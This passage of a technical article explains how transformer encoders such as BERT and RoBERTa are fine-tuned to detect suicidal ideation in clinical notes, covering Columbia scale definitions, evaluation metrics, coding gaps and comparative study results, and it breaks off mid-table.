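# Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Text with Transformer Models and the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale

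## Suicidal ideation, clinical notes and the Columbia scale

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life, ranging from a wish to be dead to a detailed plan that the person intends to carry out. Clinicians usually record these thoughts in the free text of the electronic health record (EHR). The record also contains diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which are used for billing and statistics. Suicidal ideation has an ICD code, but clinicians often leave it out, so anyone who wants to identify patients who had suicidal thoughts has to search the notes.

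Reading clinical notes by hand is slow, and researchers have turned to transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and GPT, to do it. The teams building these models must decide what counts as ideation and how serious each case is. Many have borrowed those criteria from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured interview that grades suicidal thoughts in five levels and classifies suicidal behavior separately. Its developers wrote it for interviewers, who can ask a patient again when an answer is unclear, whereas a model has only the finished note to work from.

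### Thoughts, plans and acts

The terms below sound like everyday English but have narrower meanings. The definitions follow the full version of the interview, *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, by Posner, Brent and colleagues (2009). "Passive" and "active" are common clinical shorthand; Los Angeles County's *Columbia Suicide Severity Risk Scale* (2025), for example, applies them to the first two questions. All the note sentences are invented.

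| Term | Meaning | Invented note sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Passive ideation | A wish to be dead or not to wake up, without thoughts of killing oneself | "Says it would be a relief not to wake up; denies thoughts of killing herself." |
| Active ideation | Thoughts of killing oneself | "Has thought about killing himself most evenings this week." |
| Plan | Details of the act, at least partly worked out | "Has decided when and where he would end his life." |
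| Intent | Some intention of acting on the thoughts | "Expects to act on these thoughts if sent home." |
| Attempt | A potentially self-injurious act with at least some wish to die | "Took an overdose on Sunday, wanting to die; no lasting harm." |
| Non-suicidal self-injury | Deliberate self-harm without any wish to die | "Cuts forearm to relieve tension, no wish to die when she does it." |

Several of these boundaries are easy to get wrong from a note. A patient who has thought of an overdose, but not of a time or place, has a method in mind but no plan. An attempt requires neither an injury nor complete certainty about dying. Non-suicidal self-injury can be physically identical to an attempt and differ only in motive. The form allows the interviewer to infer intent, even when the patient denies it, if the act was plainly lethal and not an accident. Two careful readers can therefore disagree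 about the same terse sentence describing an overdose.

Definitions of suicidal ideation vary. In *ScAN*, a dataset of annotated hospital notes, Rawat, Kovaly and colleagues (2022) count any indication of wanting to take one's own life or harm oneself as ideation, which includes urges that the Columbia form would treat as non-suicidal. The last item of the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, also combines thoughts of being better off dead with thoughts of hurting oneself. If a team trains a model on one definition and tests it on another, some of the apparent errors will result from the difference in definitions.

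### Scoring a code, a reader or a model

The same arithmetic applies to a diagnosis code, a second human reader and a neural network. Suppose a psychiatrist reads 1,000 notes and finds ideation in 100 of them. Those judgments are the reference labels. A model then flags 120 of the same 1,000 notes.

| Invented counts | Psychiatrist: ideation | Psychiatrist: no ideation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
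| Model flags the note | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision (positive predictive value in clinical papers) is the share of flagged notes that are true cases, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall (sensitivity) is the share of true cases that the model flagged, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. For several categories, researchers often report a macro F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, which gives rare and common categories equal weight.

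Accuracy is a poor guide here. The model above is right on 94 percent of notes, but a model that never flagged anything would be right on 90 percent. Specificity, the share of notes without ideation that the model leaves unflagged, is 860 of 900, or 0.96, which also makes the model look better than it is. In a clinic where only 10 notes in 1,000 contain ideation, the same model would find 8 of them and raise about 44 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.15, even though its recall and specificity would be unchanged.

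Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The model and the psychiatrist agree on 940 of 1,000 notes. Two readers who flagged 12 and 10 percent of notes at random would agree on 80.4 percent of them (0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90). Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, which gives (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kappa is most often used to measure inter-rater agreement, where both readers are human and neither reader's labels are treated as the correct answers.

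Calculating the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires the model's scores before anyone sets a cut-off for flagging, so a table like this one is not enough. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, and a model that scores at random would get 0.5. The invented notes contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the true case scored higher in 85,500 of them. The AUROC does not depend on how rare the cases are, so a model with a high AUROC can still have very low precision in the low-prevalence clinic.

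### What diagnosis codes leave out

Papers in this field often open by stating that ICD codes capture only 3 percent of suicidal ideation. Rawat and colleagues put it as 3 percent of ideation "events", with the other 97 percent in the notes. The figure comes from a more specific count in *Monitoring Suicidal Patients in Primary Care Using Electronic Health Records* (Anderson, Pace and colleagues, 2015). The study covered patients with a new episode of depression at eight US primary care practices, with data from 1998 to 2011. A program built on key words and hand-written rules searched the history of present illness section of the notes for 15,761 patients. It found current ideation in 1,025 of them, and 30 of those patients, or 3 percent, also had the ICD code. Kappa between notes and codes was 0.036, barely better than chance. For attempts, 16 of 86 patients, or 19 percent, had a code.

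The 3 percent figure uses the program's flags as its denominator, so false flags would make it too low. When the team checked the program by hand on 1,839 records, its specificity was between 0.911 and 0.964. At the higher value, and assuming that it carries over from records to patients, roughly 550 of the 1,025 flags would be false. The share of real cases with a code would then be nearer 6 percent than 3, which is still very low. The exact figure is also unreliable because the ideation code was only introduced in 2005, seven years into the study period, and because more than half of the wider cohort of 32,385 patients had notes fields that were empty or that the program could not process.

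A comparison that doesn't rely on the program gives a similar result. Of 85 patients who reported on the PHQ-9 that they had such thoughts on more than half the days, 4 had the code. Anderson and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: the code is supplementary, the main diagnosis of depression is already on the chart, clinicians have little time, and recording a suicide risk brings legal and administrative duties. They also acknowledge that some clinicians may have talked to the patient and concluded that there was no ideation to code.

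Newer figures vary widely. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* (2023) examined 600 children's emergency visits, 144 of which involved ideation. Codes identified 105 of the 144, a recall of 0.73, and produced 98 false positives. *Children and Young People Presenting in a Pediatric Emergency Department* (2022) found that staff at a hospital in north-west England used the "suicidal thoughts" code in only 10 percent of cases, although every patient in the sample had come in with suicidal ideation. They most often used the label "social problems". Local coding habits seem to matter at least as much as whether a patient is seen in an emergency department, where the crisis is the reason for the visit, or by a family doctor.

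A study can overstate the recall of codes for suicide attempts and self-harm if it oversamples patients who have a code. In *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (2025), reviewers compared these codes with the notes of 400 patients and found a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.99. Half of those patients were selected because they had a code. Among the 200 without one, the reviewers found 2 missed cases. In a hospital with 200 coded patients and 20,000 uncoded ones, the same miss rate of 1 percent would leave about 200 cases uncoded and lower recall to around 0.45.

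The codes are generally stronger on precision than on recall, but their precision varies. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) cites earlier work that put precision at 0.96 for ideation and 0.85 for attempts, while *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing* (Bejan et al., 2022) cites a value as low as 0.59 for attempts in a sample of 5,543 charts. A patient with a code probably did have suicidal thoughts, but the absence of a code is only weak evidence that a patient did not.

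Better coding would not close the whole gap either. *Identifying undiagnosed high-risk suicidality cases through comorbidity-adjusted risk modeling* (2025) points out that ICD-10 has a code for suicidal ideation at the present visit but none for a history of it. The ideation code also does not distinguish a fleeting wish to be dead from a plan to attempt suicide within days. If clinicians record that difference at all, they mostly do so in free text.

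### How the Columbia scale works

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Pittsburgh developed the C-SSRS with support from the US National Institute of Mental Health, for a study of treatments for suicidal adolescents with depression, published in 2007. This history comes from the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*. The Project distributes the scale, and its director, Kelly Posner Gerstenhaber, is the scale's lead author. Earlier researchers had used terms for suicidal behavior inconsistently, which made rates hard to compare. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted the scale's definitions of suicidal behavior in 2011, and in 2012 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the scale the standard for measuring suicidal ideation and behavior in clinical trials.

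The full interview begins with the severity of ideation, in five levels:

1. Wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
2. Non-specific active suicidal thoughts, with no method, intent or plan.
3. Active ideation with a method in mind, but no specific plan and no intent to act.
4. Active ideation with some intent to act, but no specific plan.
5. Active ideation with a specific plan and the intent to carry it out.

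The interviewer asks everyone the first two questions, and asks the other three only if the patient answers "yes" to the second. The patient's score is the highest level reached, or 0 if none is reached. The scale has no level for a patient with a detailed plan but no intention of using it, because level 3 rules out a plan and level 5 requires intent. An interviewer can ask further questions until it is clear which level fits, but an annotator working from a note has to choose a convention for such cases.

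After any "yes", the interviewer rates the intensity of the worst ideation on five items: how often the thoughts occur, how long they last, how well the patient can control them, whether anything such as family or religion deters the patient from acting, and the reasons for the thoughts. For reasons, wanting to end pain scores high, and wanting attention or a reaction from others scores low. Each item has a maximum score of 5. Three items allow a 0 for "does not apply" or, for control, when the patient does not try to control the thoughts, so the total ranges from 2 to 25.

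The scale covers suicidal behavior in a section separate from the five levels of ideation. Posner and colleagues distinguish an actual attempt, an interrupted attempt (somebody or something stops the person before the act begins), an aborted attempt (the person stops themselves) and preparatory acts such as buying pills or writing a suicide note. The interviewer also records non-suicidal self-injury. For actual attempts, the interviewer rates medical damage from 0 to 5, where 5 is death. If the damage was 0, a second rating covers how lethal the act could have been.

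Each answer on the Columbia scale applies to a specific period. The lifetime/recent version records ideation for the time when the patient felt most suicidal and for the past month, and behavior for the patient's lifetime and the past three months. Other versions cover the past week or the time since the last visit. An ideation level is ambiguous without its period, since a patient can be at 5 for lifetime and 0 for the past month.

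### The short screener and its colors

Most hospitals do not give the full interview when patients arrive. Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen with Triage Points for Emergency Department* shortens it to six questions. The five ideation questions cover the past month, and one question on behavior covers the patient's lifetime and the past three months. A patient who answers "no" to question 2 skips to question 6. Versions of the screener for several settings have colored answer boxes, and *Identifying and Managing Suicidality in Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (2021), a guide for clinicians, explains what the colors mean. The table combines this color key with the emergency department's next steps.

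| Most serious answer | Risk | Color | Next step in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to questions 1, 2 and 6 | Minimal | White | None listed |
| "Yes" to 1 or 2 | Low | Yellow | Behavioral health referral at discharge |
| "Yes" to 3, or behavior more than three months ago | Moderate | Orange | Behavioral health referral at discharge |
| "Yes" to 4 or 5, or behavior in the past three months | High | Red | Immediate notification of a physician or behavioral health staff, and safety precautions |

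The cut-offs are fairly consistent across documents, but the risk labels vary. Columbia Lighthouse Project's *SAFE-T Protocol with C-SSRS (Columbia Risk and Protective Factors) Lifetime/Recent* (2026) has no minimal category and puts people with no suicidal history under low risk, together with anyone whose ideation ended more than a month ago. It also lets a clinician assign moderate risk to a patient with many risk factors and few protective ones, whatever the patient answered. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* reports that a safety board at Vanderbilt University Medical Center drew up its own color groups, starting with green for patients who report no ideation. The meaning of "positive" also varies. Columbia Lighthouse Project's *FAQ* reserves the word for high-risk answers, so a patient who reports only a wish to be dead has not screened positive.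 A researcher who counts any "yes" as positive is therefore studying a different group of patients.

### What the 2011 validation tested

The main early evidence for the scale is a 2011 validation by Posner and co-authors, which used three studies designed for other purposes. *Data Supplement for Posner et al., The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Posner et al., 2011) describes the samples. The first was 124 adolescents who had attempted suicide, or started an attempt that somebody interrupted, in the previous 90 days. The second was 312 depressed adolescents in a trial of the antidepressant escitalopram, whose investigators had excluded patients they considered a suicide risk. The third was 237 adults in emergency departments, 124 of whom had attempted suicide.

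The team tested whether ideation ratings on the new scale correlated with those on older ones. Among the adolescent attempters, the severity level correlated at 0.52 with the worst-point score on the Scale for Suicide Ideation, an established interview. Among the emergency patients, it correlated at 0.69 with the interview's total score. In the escitalopram trial, where few patients reported any ideation, the correlation with a self-report questionnaire was only 0.36. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently items vary together, was about 0.94 for the five intensity items in the first sample but 0.73 in the other two.

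The results for behavior were much stronger. Three outside experts, who did not know which treatment each patient had received, used written narratives to classify possible suicidal events among the adolescent attempters. Measured against their classifications, the scale had a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 96 percent for actual and interrupted attempts. In the emergency sample, the scale was measured against an older history form and had a sensitivity of 100 percent for actual attempts, 94 percent for interrupted attempts and 93 percent for aborted attempts.

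The perfect sensitivity in the adolescent study rests on only about two dozen events, and the same interviewers often gave the C-SSRS and the comparison scale in the same session, which inflates agreement between the two. The design also made it impossible to test whether two raters would place the same patient at the same level, though the team cited other studies that had tested this. Agreement between raters matters more for anyone who wants to use the five levels as labels for text, and good agreement between interviewers would not show that people reading charts would also agree. *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2012), a letter in response, called the work an important first step and noted that the scale was already in use in patient groups for which nobody had yet validated it.

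The C-SSRS measures what a person reports, when asked directly, about suicidal thoughts and acts in a stated period, with some room for the interviewer's judgment. It is not a diagnosis, and it predicts suicidal behavior only weakly. According to the 2021 guide, only 9 to 16 percent of clinical trial patients with a positive result went on to such behavior.

The Columbia scale's developers did not design it to rate written text, but they do let interviewers use medical records to supplement a patient's answers. In a critique of the scale, Giddens, Sheehan and Sheehan trace its definitions to the Columbia Suicide History Form, which began as a tool for extracting information from charts. (David Sheehan wrote a competing scale.) The ideation levels are harder to apply to notes because they depend on follow-up questions. If a note mentions suicidal thoughts but not intent, a reader cannot tell,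 as an interviewer could, whether the patient denied intent or the clinician never asked.

### The Columbia algorithm for events already on record

An older Columbia instrument with a similar name, the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), starts from written accounts. The FDA commissioned it to find out whether antidepressants raised the risk of suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people. The drug companies' trial reports described possible suicidal events in inconsistent terms. Posner, Oquendo and colleagues (2007), in *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*, describe how experts sorted 427 adverse events from 25 pediatric trials under one set of definitions.

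GPnotebook's *Columbia Classification Algorithm for Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)* groups the algorithm's eight categories as suicidal, nonsuicidal and indeterminate. The suicidal categories are completed suicide, attempt, preparatory acts and ideation. The nonsuicidal ones are self-injury without suicidal intent and events with no deliberate self-harm, such as accidents. The indeterminate ones are self-injury with unknown intent and reports with too little information to classify. C-CASA involves no patient interview and puts all ideation in a single category, so it cannot supply the severity levels that draw researchers to the C-SSRS. Unlike the C-SSRS's five-level scale, however, it gives a chart reader a way to classify inconclusive reports.

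## How a BERT-style model classifies a single note

BERT is an encoder model, which turns text into numbers. A small added layer then predicts labels from those numbers. Google researchers released BERT in 2018, already trained on general English. To use it on clinical notes, a team has to fine-tune it, which means training it further on notes that people have labeled.

An invented note reads, "Thoughts of ending his life most evenings. Overdosed in 2019, wanting to die. Denies cutting." A psychiatrist would label it for suicidal ideation and a past suicide attempt, but not for non-suicidal self-injury.

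### From words to a summary vector

The software first cuts the note into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Devlin, Chang and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens in *BERT* (2018), so "evenings" might stay whole while "overdosed" might become "over", "dose" and "d". The software puts a special classification token in front of the note. It then gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position and its segment (BERT can take two texts at once, but here there is only one).

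At this stage the vector for "cutting" contains no information about the word "denies". Self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, adds that context. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "cutting", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the note, divides each result by a constant, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of all the values feeds into the new vector for "cutting". If training has made the key of "denies" a good match for the query of "cutting", much of that sum comes from the value of "denies".

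The base-size BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Each layer runs this attention operation 12 times in parallel with different matrices. Each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, whereas a token in a GPT-style model can draw only on those before it. BERT can therefore interpret "overdosed" using the later phrase "wanting to die", which distinguishes an attempt from an accident.

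After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector for the classification token. Every layer updates this vector using the whole note, so it can act as a summary. It becomes a useful summary only through fine-tuning, and Devlin and colleagues warn that before then it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence.

### Scores, probabilities and the cut-off

The classification layer holds 768 weights for each label. It multiplies them by the summary vector and adds up the products (plus a constant), which gives one score per label. With four labels, that makes 3,072 new weights on top of the 110 million pretrained parameters. The scores can be any number, positive or negative, and there are two common ways to turn them into probabilities:

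- Sigmoid: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), applied to each score z separately.
- Softmax: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)), applied to all k scores together, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The table applies both to invented scores for the note above.

| Label | Correct answer | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | Yes | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Suicide attempt | Yes | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
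| Non-suicidal self-injury | No | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Exposure to another person's suicide | No | −3.0 | 0.05 | Below 0.01 |

The sigmoid gives both correct labels, ideation and attempt, probabilities above 0.5. The softmax lowers attempt to 0.26 because the probabilities of all the labels must sum to 1. The sigmoid is therefore the right choice when several labels can be true of the same note. The softmax suits mutually exclusive categories, such as the highest level of ideation on the Columbia scale, since each patient has exactly one.

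Fine-tuning usually measures how wrong the probabilities are with the cross-entropy loss. For a softmax, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct category. For sigmoids, each label contributes −ln(p) if the correct answer is "yes" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "no". The loss for the sigmoid column above is 0.13 + 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.80. If the model had given ideation a probability of 0.05, that label alone would have contributed 3.0, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The training software calculates how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts all of them slightly, including the pretrained ones, then moves on to the next batch of notes. One pass through all the training notes is called an epoch.

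Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a probability into a flag. The usual default, 0.5, is often not the best. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved that the cut-off with the highest F1 is half of that highest F1, provided the probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 70 percent of notes scored 0.7 really contain ideation. If such a model can reach an F1 of at most 0.80, it does so by flagging every note scored 0.40 or higher. But F1 weights missed cases and false alarms equally, which a clinic may not want.

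Fine-tuned encoders tend to be over-confident. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve encoders on Reddit posts and had to divide each model's scores by a constant between 1.32 and 1.52 to calibrate it. Dividing the invented ideation score by 1.4 would lower its probability from 0.88 to 0.81. With a sigmoid, this correction never moves a probability across 0.5, but it matters when the cut-off is not 0.5 or when a clinician sees the probability itself.

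### Pretraining and four common encoders

BERT's general knowledge of English comes from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues selected 15 percent of the tokens in each text, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task needs human labels, so they could train on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Other teams have since changed the pretraining method or continued the training on specialized text.

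| Encoder | Starting point | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | From scratch | Books and Wikipedia, 16 GB |
| RoBERTa | From scratch | The same, plus news, web pages and stories, 160 GB |
| BioClinicalBERT | BioBERT, a BERT with further training on biomedical articles | About 2 million hospital notes |
| MentalBERT | BERT | 13.7 million sentences from Reddit |

RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was badly undertrained. They used ten times as much text and larger batches, dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, and switched to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. They also used dynamic masking, which hides different tokens each time the model sees the same text. Dynamic masking alone changed the scores on three benchmarks by no more than 0.4 points.

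BioClinicalBERT was trained on notes from the intensive care units of one hospital, drawn from MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified records. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues report that the model clearly beat plain BERT on three of five clinical tasks. BioBERT achieved much of this gain without the hospital notes. On a test of whether one clinical sentence follows from another, accuracy was 77.6 percent for BERT, 80.8 percent for BioBERT and 82.7 percent after further training on the hospital notes. On a 2012 test of finding clinical terms, this training did not improve BioBERT's score. The language of intensive care also differs from that of a psychiatric interview.

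MentalBERT's training text is closer to the subject of suicidal ideation but less like clinical notes in style. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the model on posts from forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, where people write about themselves in the first person, whereas clinicians write about somebody else, often in shorthand. They released it with a RoBERTa-based version, MentalRoBERTa, for detecting mental disorders in online posts, and described that use as non-clinical.

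### Notes longer than 512 tokens

BERT and the other three encoders accept at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Raising the limit is difficult mainly because attention compares every token with every other, which takes far more computation as the text gets longer. A text of 512 tokens has about 262,000 pairs to compare, and one of 4,096 tokens has 16.8 million, or 64 times as many.

Truncation, the easiest way to handle a long note, keeps the first 512 tokens and drops the rest. If the clinician put the suicide risk assessment at the end of a long evaluation, the model never receives it. Chunking avoids this by splitting the note into segments, encoding each one separately and combining the summary vectors, for example by taking the highest value in each of the 768 positions. A cut can separate words that belong together, such as "denies" and "cutting", so it helps to overlap neighboring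 segments.

Sparse attention changes the model so that it can process longer text. *A Comparative Study of Pretrained Language Models for Long Clinical Text* (2023) describes two such models, Longformer and BigBird, which handle up to 4,096 tokens. Most tokens attend only to a sliding window of neighbors, while a few, including the classification token, attend to the whole text. Computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. In *Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird*, Li, Wehbe and colleagues (2022) trained both models further on clinical text and found that the resulting models outperformed ClinicalBERT on every task they tested.

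*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) compared all three approaches on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, which averaged well over 2,000 tokens. The models had to predict which of the 50 most frequent diagnosis and procedure codes applied to each summary. The scores are micro F1, a single F1 calculated from the pooled decisions on all codes.

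| Input | Micro F1 |
|---|---|
| 512 tokens chosen at random | 51.1 |
| First 512 tokens | 56.1 |
| Longformer, up to 4,096 tokens | 68.2 |
| Chunking, up to 4,096 tokens | 69.5 |
| Chunking, up to 8,192 tokens | 70.1 |

The models for long text also had an extra attention mechanism for each label, but it added only one or two points in separate tests, so most of the 12-point gap between truncation and Longformer must come from the additional text. Long-range connections within the text mattered less. When Dai and colleagues narrowed Longformer's window from 512 tokens to 32, its F1 on the development set fell only from 68.5 to 67.9. The evidence for a code apparently sits in short passages that can be anywhere in the document. The same is probably true of suicidal ideation, which a clinician may record in a single sentence.

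Some newer encoders have a much higher token limit. BioClinical ModernBERT, which was built for medical text, accepts 8,192 tokens and restricts two-thirds of its attention layers to local windows (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *BioClinical ModernBERT*).

### The Houston psychiatric evaluations

*Suicide Phenotyping from Clinical Notes in Safety-Net Psychiatric Hospital Using Multi-Label Classification* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested all four common encoders on 500 initial psychiatric evaluations written between 2001 and 2021 at Harris County Psychiatric Center, a public inpatient hospital in Houston. A team that included a panel of psychiatrists labeled each note for suicidal ideation, suicide attempts, non-suicidal self-injury and exposure to another person's suicide. Of the 500 notes, 225 had more than one label, 172 had exactly one, and 103 had none.

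For each encoder, the team fine-tuned four yes-or-no classifiers, one per label. They used repeated five-fold cross-validation, which meant dividing the notes into five parts, training on four (400 notes), testing on the fifth (100 notes), and rotating until every part had been the test set. They did this three times with different divisions and averaged the 15 results. Of the 500 notes, 431 were shorter than 512 tokens, and the team truncated the rest.

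RoBERTa did best, so the team also fine-tuned it as a single multi-label model, with one summary vector and four sigmoids. The first row of the table is a baseline that ignores the text and gives the more common answer for each label, which is "yes" for ideation and attempts and "no" for the other two. It gets 1,443 of the 2,000 decisions right.

| Method | Accuracy | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commoner answer for each label | 0.72 | 0.67 |
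| BERT | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| MentalBERT | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, single multi-label model | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An accuracy of 0.80 is less impressive when compared with this baseline. BERT eliminated just over a quarter of the baseline's errors and raised F1 by only 0.03. The multi-label RoBERTa eliminated more than half.

The results are more uneven across labels. Lipton and colleagues showed that a model that cannot tell cases apart gets its best expected F1 by predicting "yes" every time, so that strategy is a natural baseline. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of notes with the label. For ideation, the precision is 294 of 500, or 0.588, so F1 is 2 × 0.588 / (1 + 0.588) = 0.74.

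| Label | Notes with the label | F1, always "yes" | F1, RoBERTa with one model per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 294 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Suicide attempt | 265 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Non-suicidal self-injury | 94 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Exposure to suicide | 22 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

RoBERTa clearly learned something about ideation and attempts, but its F1 of 0.86 on ideation is only 0.12 above the baseline, a smaller gain than the score alone suggests. The baseline depends on the setting. In a clinic where one note in ten mentions ideation, always answering "yes" would score 0.18, so an F1 from these inpatients is not comparable with one from primary care.

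On exposure to suicide, RoBERTa did worse than flagging every note, and BERT and BioClinicalBERT had a precision and recall of zero. There were only 22 positive notes, so each training set contained about 18 of them and each test set four or five. A model can also have a low cross-entropy loss on a rare label without distinguishing between notes. If it assigns every note a probability of 0.044, the label's true frequency, its average loss is only 0.18, and it flags nothing at a cut-off of 0.5. Teams can counter this by giving rare cases more weight in the loss or by lowering the cut-off. The models often missed phrases such as "friend attempted suicide", which differ from a record of the patient's own attempt only in their subject.

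Li and colleagues credit the multi-label design with the improvement from 0.78 to 0.81, arguing that one model can learn how the labels relate to each other. That is plausible, and the gain on self-injury was large, from 0.40 to 0.61. But the multi-label model also trained for 20 epochs, while the separate classifiers trained for 5. After accounting for batch size, the multi-label model had about 1,000 rounds of adjustment, compared with 500 for the others. The learning rate differed too. Longer training alone might well help with a label that has few examples, and the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the first. The team tried the multi-label design only with RoBERTa.

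### Does pretraining on medical or mental-health text help?

The Houston team concluded that specialized pretraining helps, because BioClinicalBERT and MentalBERT both beat BERT. The comparison is reasonable, since both models are based on BERT and share its architecture. The gains in F1 were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.02. But RoBERTa, which had no specialized pretraining, performed best. More and better general pretraining helped more than pretraining on either kind of specialized text.

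Li and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's lead to its larger corpus and its "dynamic" training. The larger corpus is the more likely reason, because dynamic masking helped little in tests by Liu and colleagues. Li and colleagues did not test MentalRoBERTa, a version with specialized pretraining that was already available. Testing it would have shown whether specialized pretraining adds to RoBERTa's advantage.

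Models pretrained on mental health text sometimes outperform general models on social media posts. *MentalBERT* includes two datasets on suicide risk. On the Twitter dataset, MentalRoBERTa and RoBERTa were nearly tied, with F1 scores of 89.0 and 88.8. On the Reddit dataset, RoBERTa led with 60.3, ahead of MentalRoBERTa with 58.6 and MentalBERT with 58.3. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for MentalBERT, with a macro F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.70 to 0.71 for BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

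Differences of this size can come from chance alone. Fine-tuning starts from a random seed, which sets the initial weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. Boulila and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder with three seeds on Reddit posts they had labeled by forum. MentalRoBERTa averaged a macro F1 of 0.832, RoBERTa 0.822, MentalBERT 0.819 and BioClinicalBERT 0.803. RoBERTa's score ranged from 0.799 to 0.835 depending on the seed, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst averages. On posts about suicidal ideation, every model scored between 0.963 and 0.968, so the choice of encoder made no practical difference. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (Kua, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same instability on a much harder task, predicting depressive symptoms at age 23 from essays written at age 11. BERT ranked first among seven encoders in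 three of five runs and last in another. None of the five specialized encoders detectably beat its general counterpart.

Specialized pretraining is more likely to help with clinical notes, because little text of that kind is on the public web. Sounack and colleagues compared ModernBERT with a version they had trained further on biomedical and clinical text, testing how well each identified 14 conditions in MIMIC-III patient notes. The further training raised F1 from 48.4 to 58.1 for the base size, but only from 58.3 to 60.8 for the large size, so the large general model was about as good as the base clinical one. Over 95 percent of the clinical pretraining text was also MIMIC data, from the same hospital as the test notes, so some of the benefit may not carry over to other hospitals.

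Two other comparisons also favor models trained on clinical text, though neither is conclusive. In *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, a Dutch RoBERTa trained on clinical text averaged an F1 of 0.74 on Dutch notes, and a general Dutch RoBERTa averaged 0.69. The study describes their performance as similar. The review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* cites work by Lehman and co-authors in which a fine-tuned clinical RoBERTa outperformed the far larger GPT-3 on clinical tasks.

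A hospital can also continue the pretraining on its own unlabeled notes. Dai and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa on the MIMIC-III summaries, which improved its scores substantially. It then scored higher than a publicly available RoBERTa of the same size that other researchers had trained from scratch on biomedical articles and clinical notes. Public collections contain few psychiatric evaluations, so for these notes, continuing the pretraining in-house may be more useful than using a model trained on intensive-care notes or Reddit posts.

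## Combining many notes, with negation and time

A hospital stay usually produces many notes, and they can disagree. *Enhancing Suicide Risk Classification* (Mai, Le and colleagues, 2026) prints excerpts from the stay of a 33-year-old woman admitted after an overdose. The discharge summary lists several earlier suicide attempts and a recent visit to another hospital for suicidal ideation. A nurse's note from the first night describes a large overdose. Fourteen hours later, another nurse wrote that the patient loudly denied any suicidal intent and said she had taken only a couple of tablets, upset that a shelter had no bed for her.

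A classifier that handles one note at a time could give a different answer for each note. To get one answer for the patient's whole stay, a system has to separate the present from the past and weigh conflicting accounts of the same event.

### Why one sentence is rarely enough

Much of the difficulty already appears in single sentences. The invented examples below all contain words that a simple search would flag.

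| Note sentence | Difficulty | Correct interpretation |
|---|---|---|
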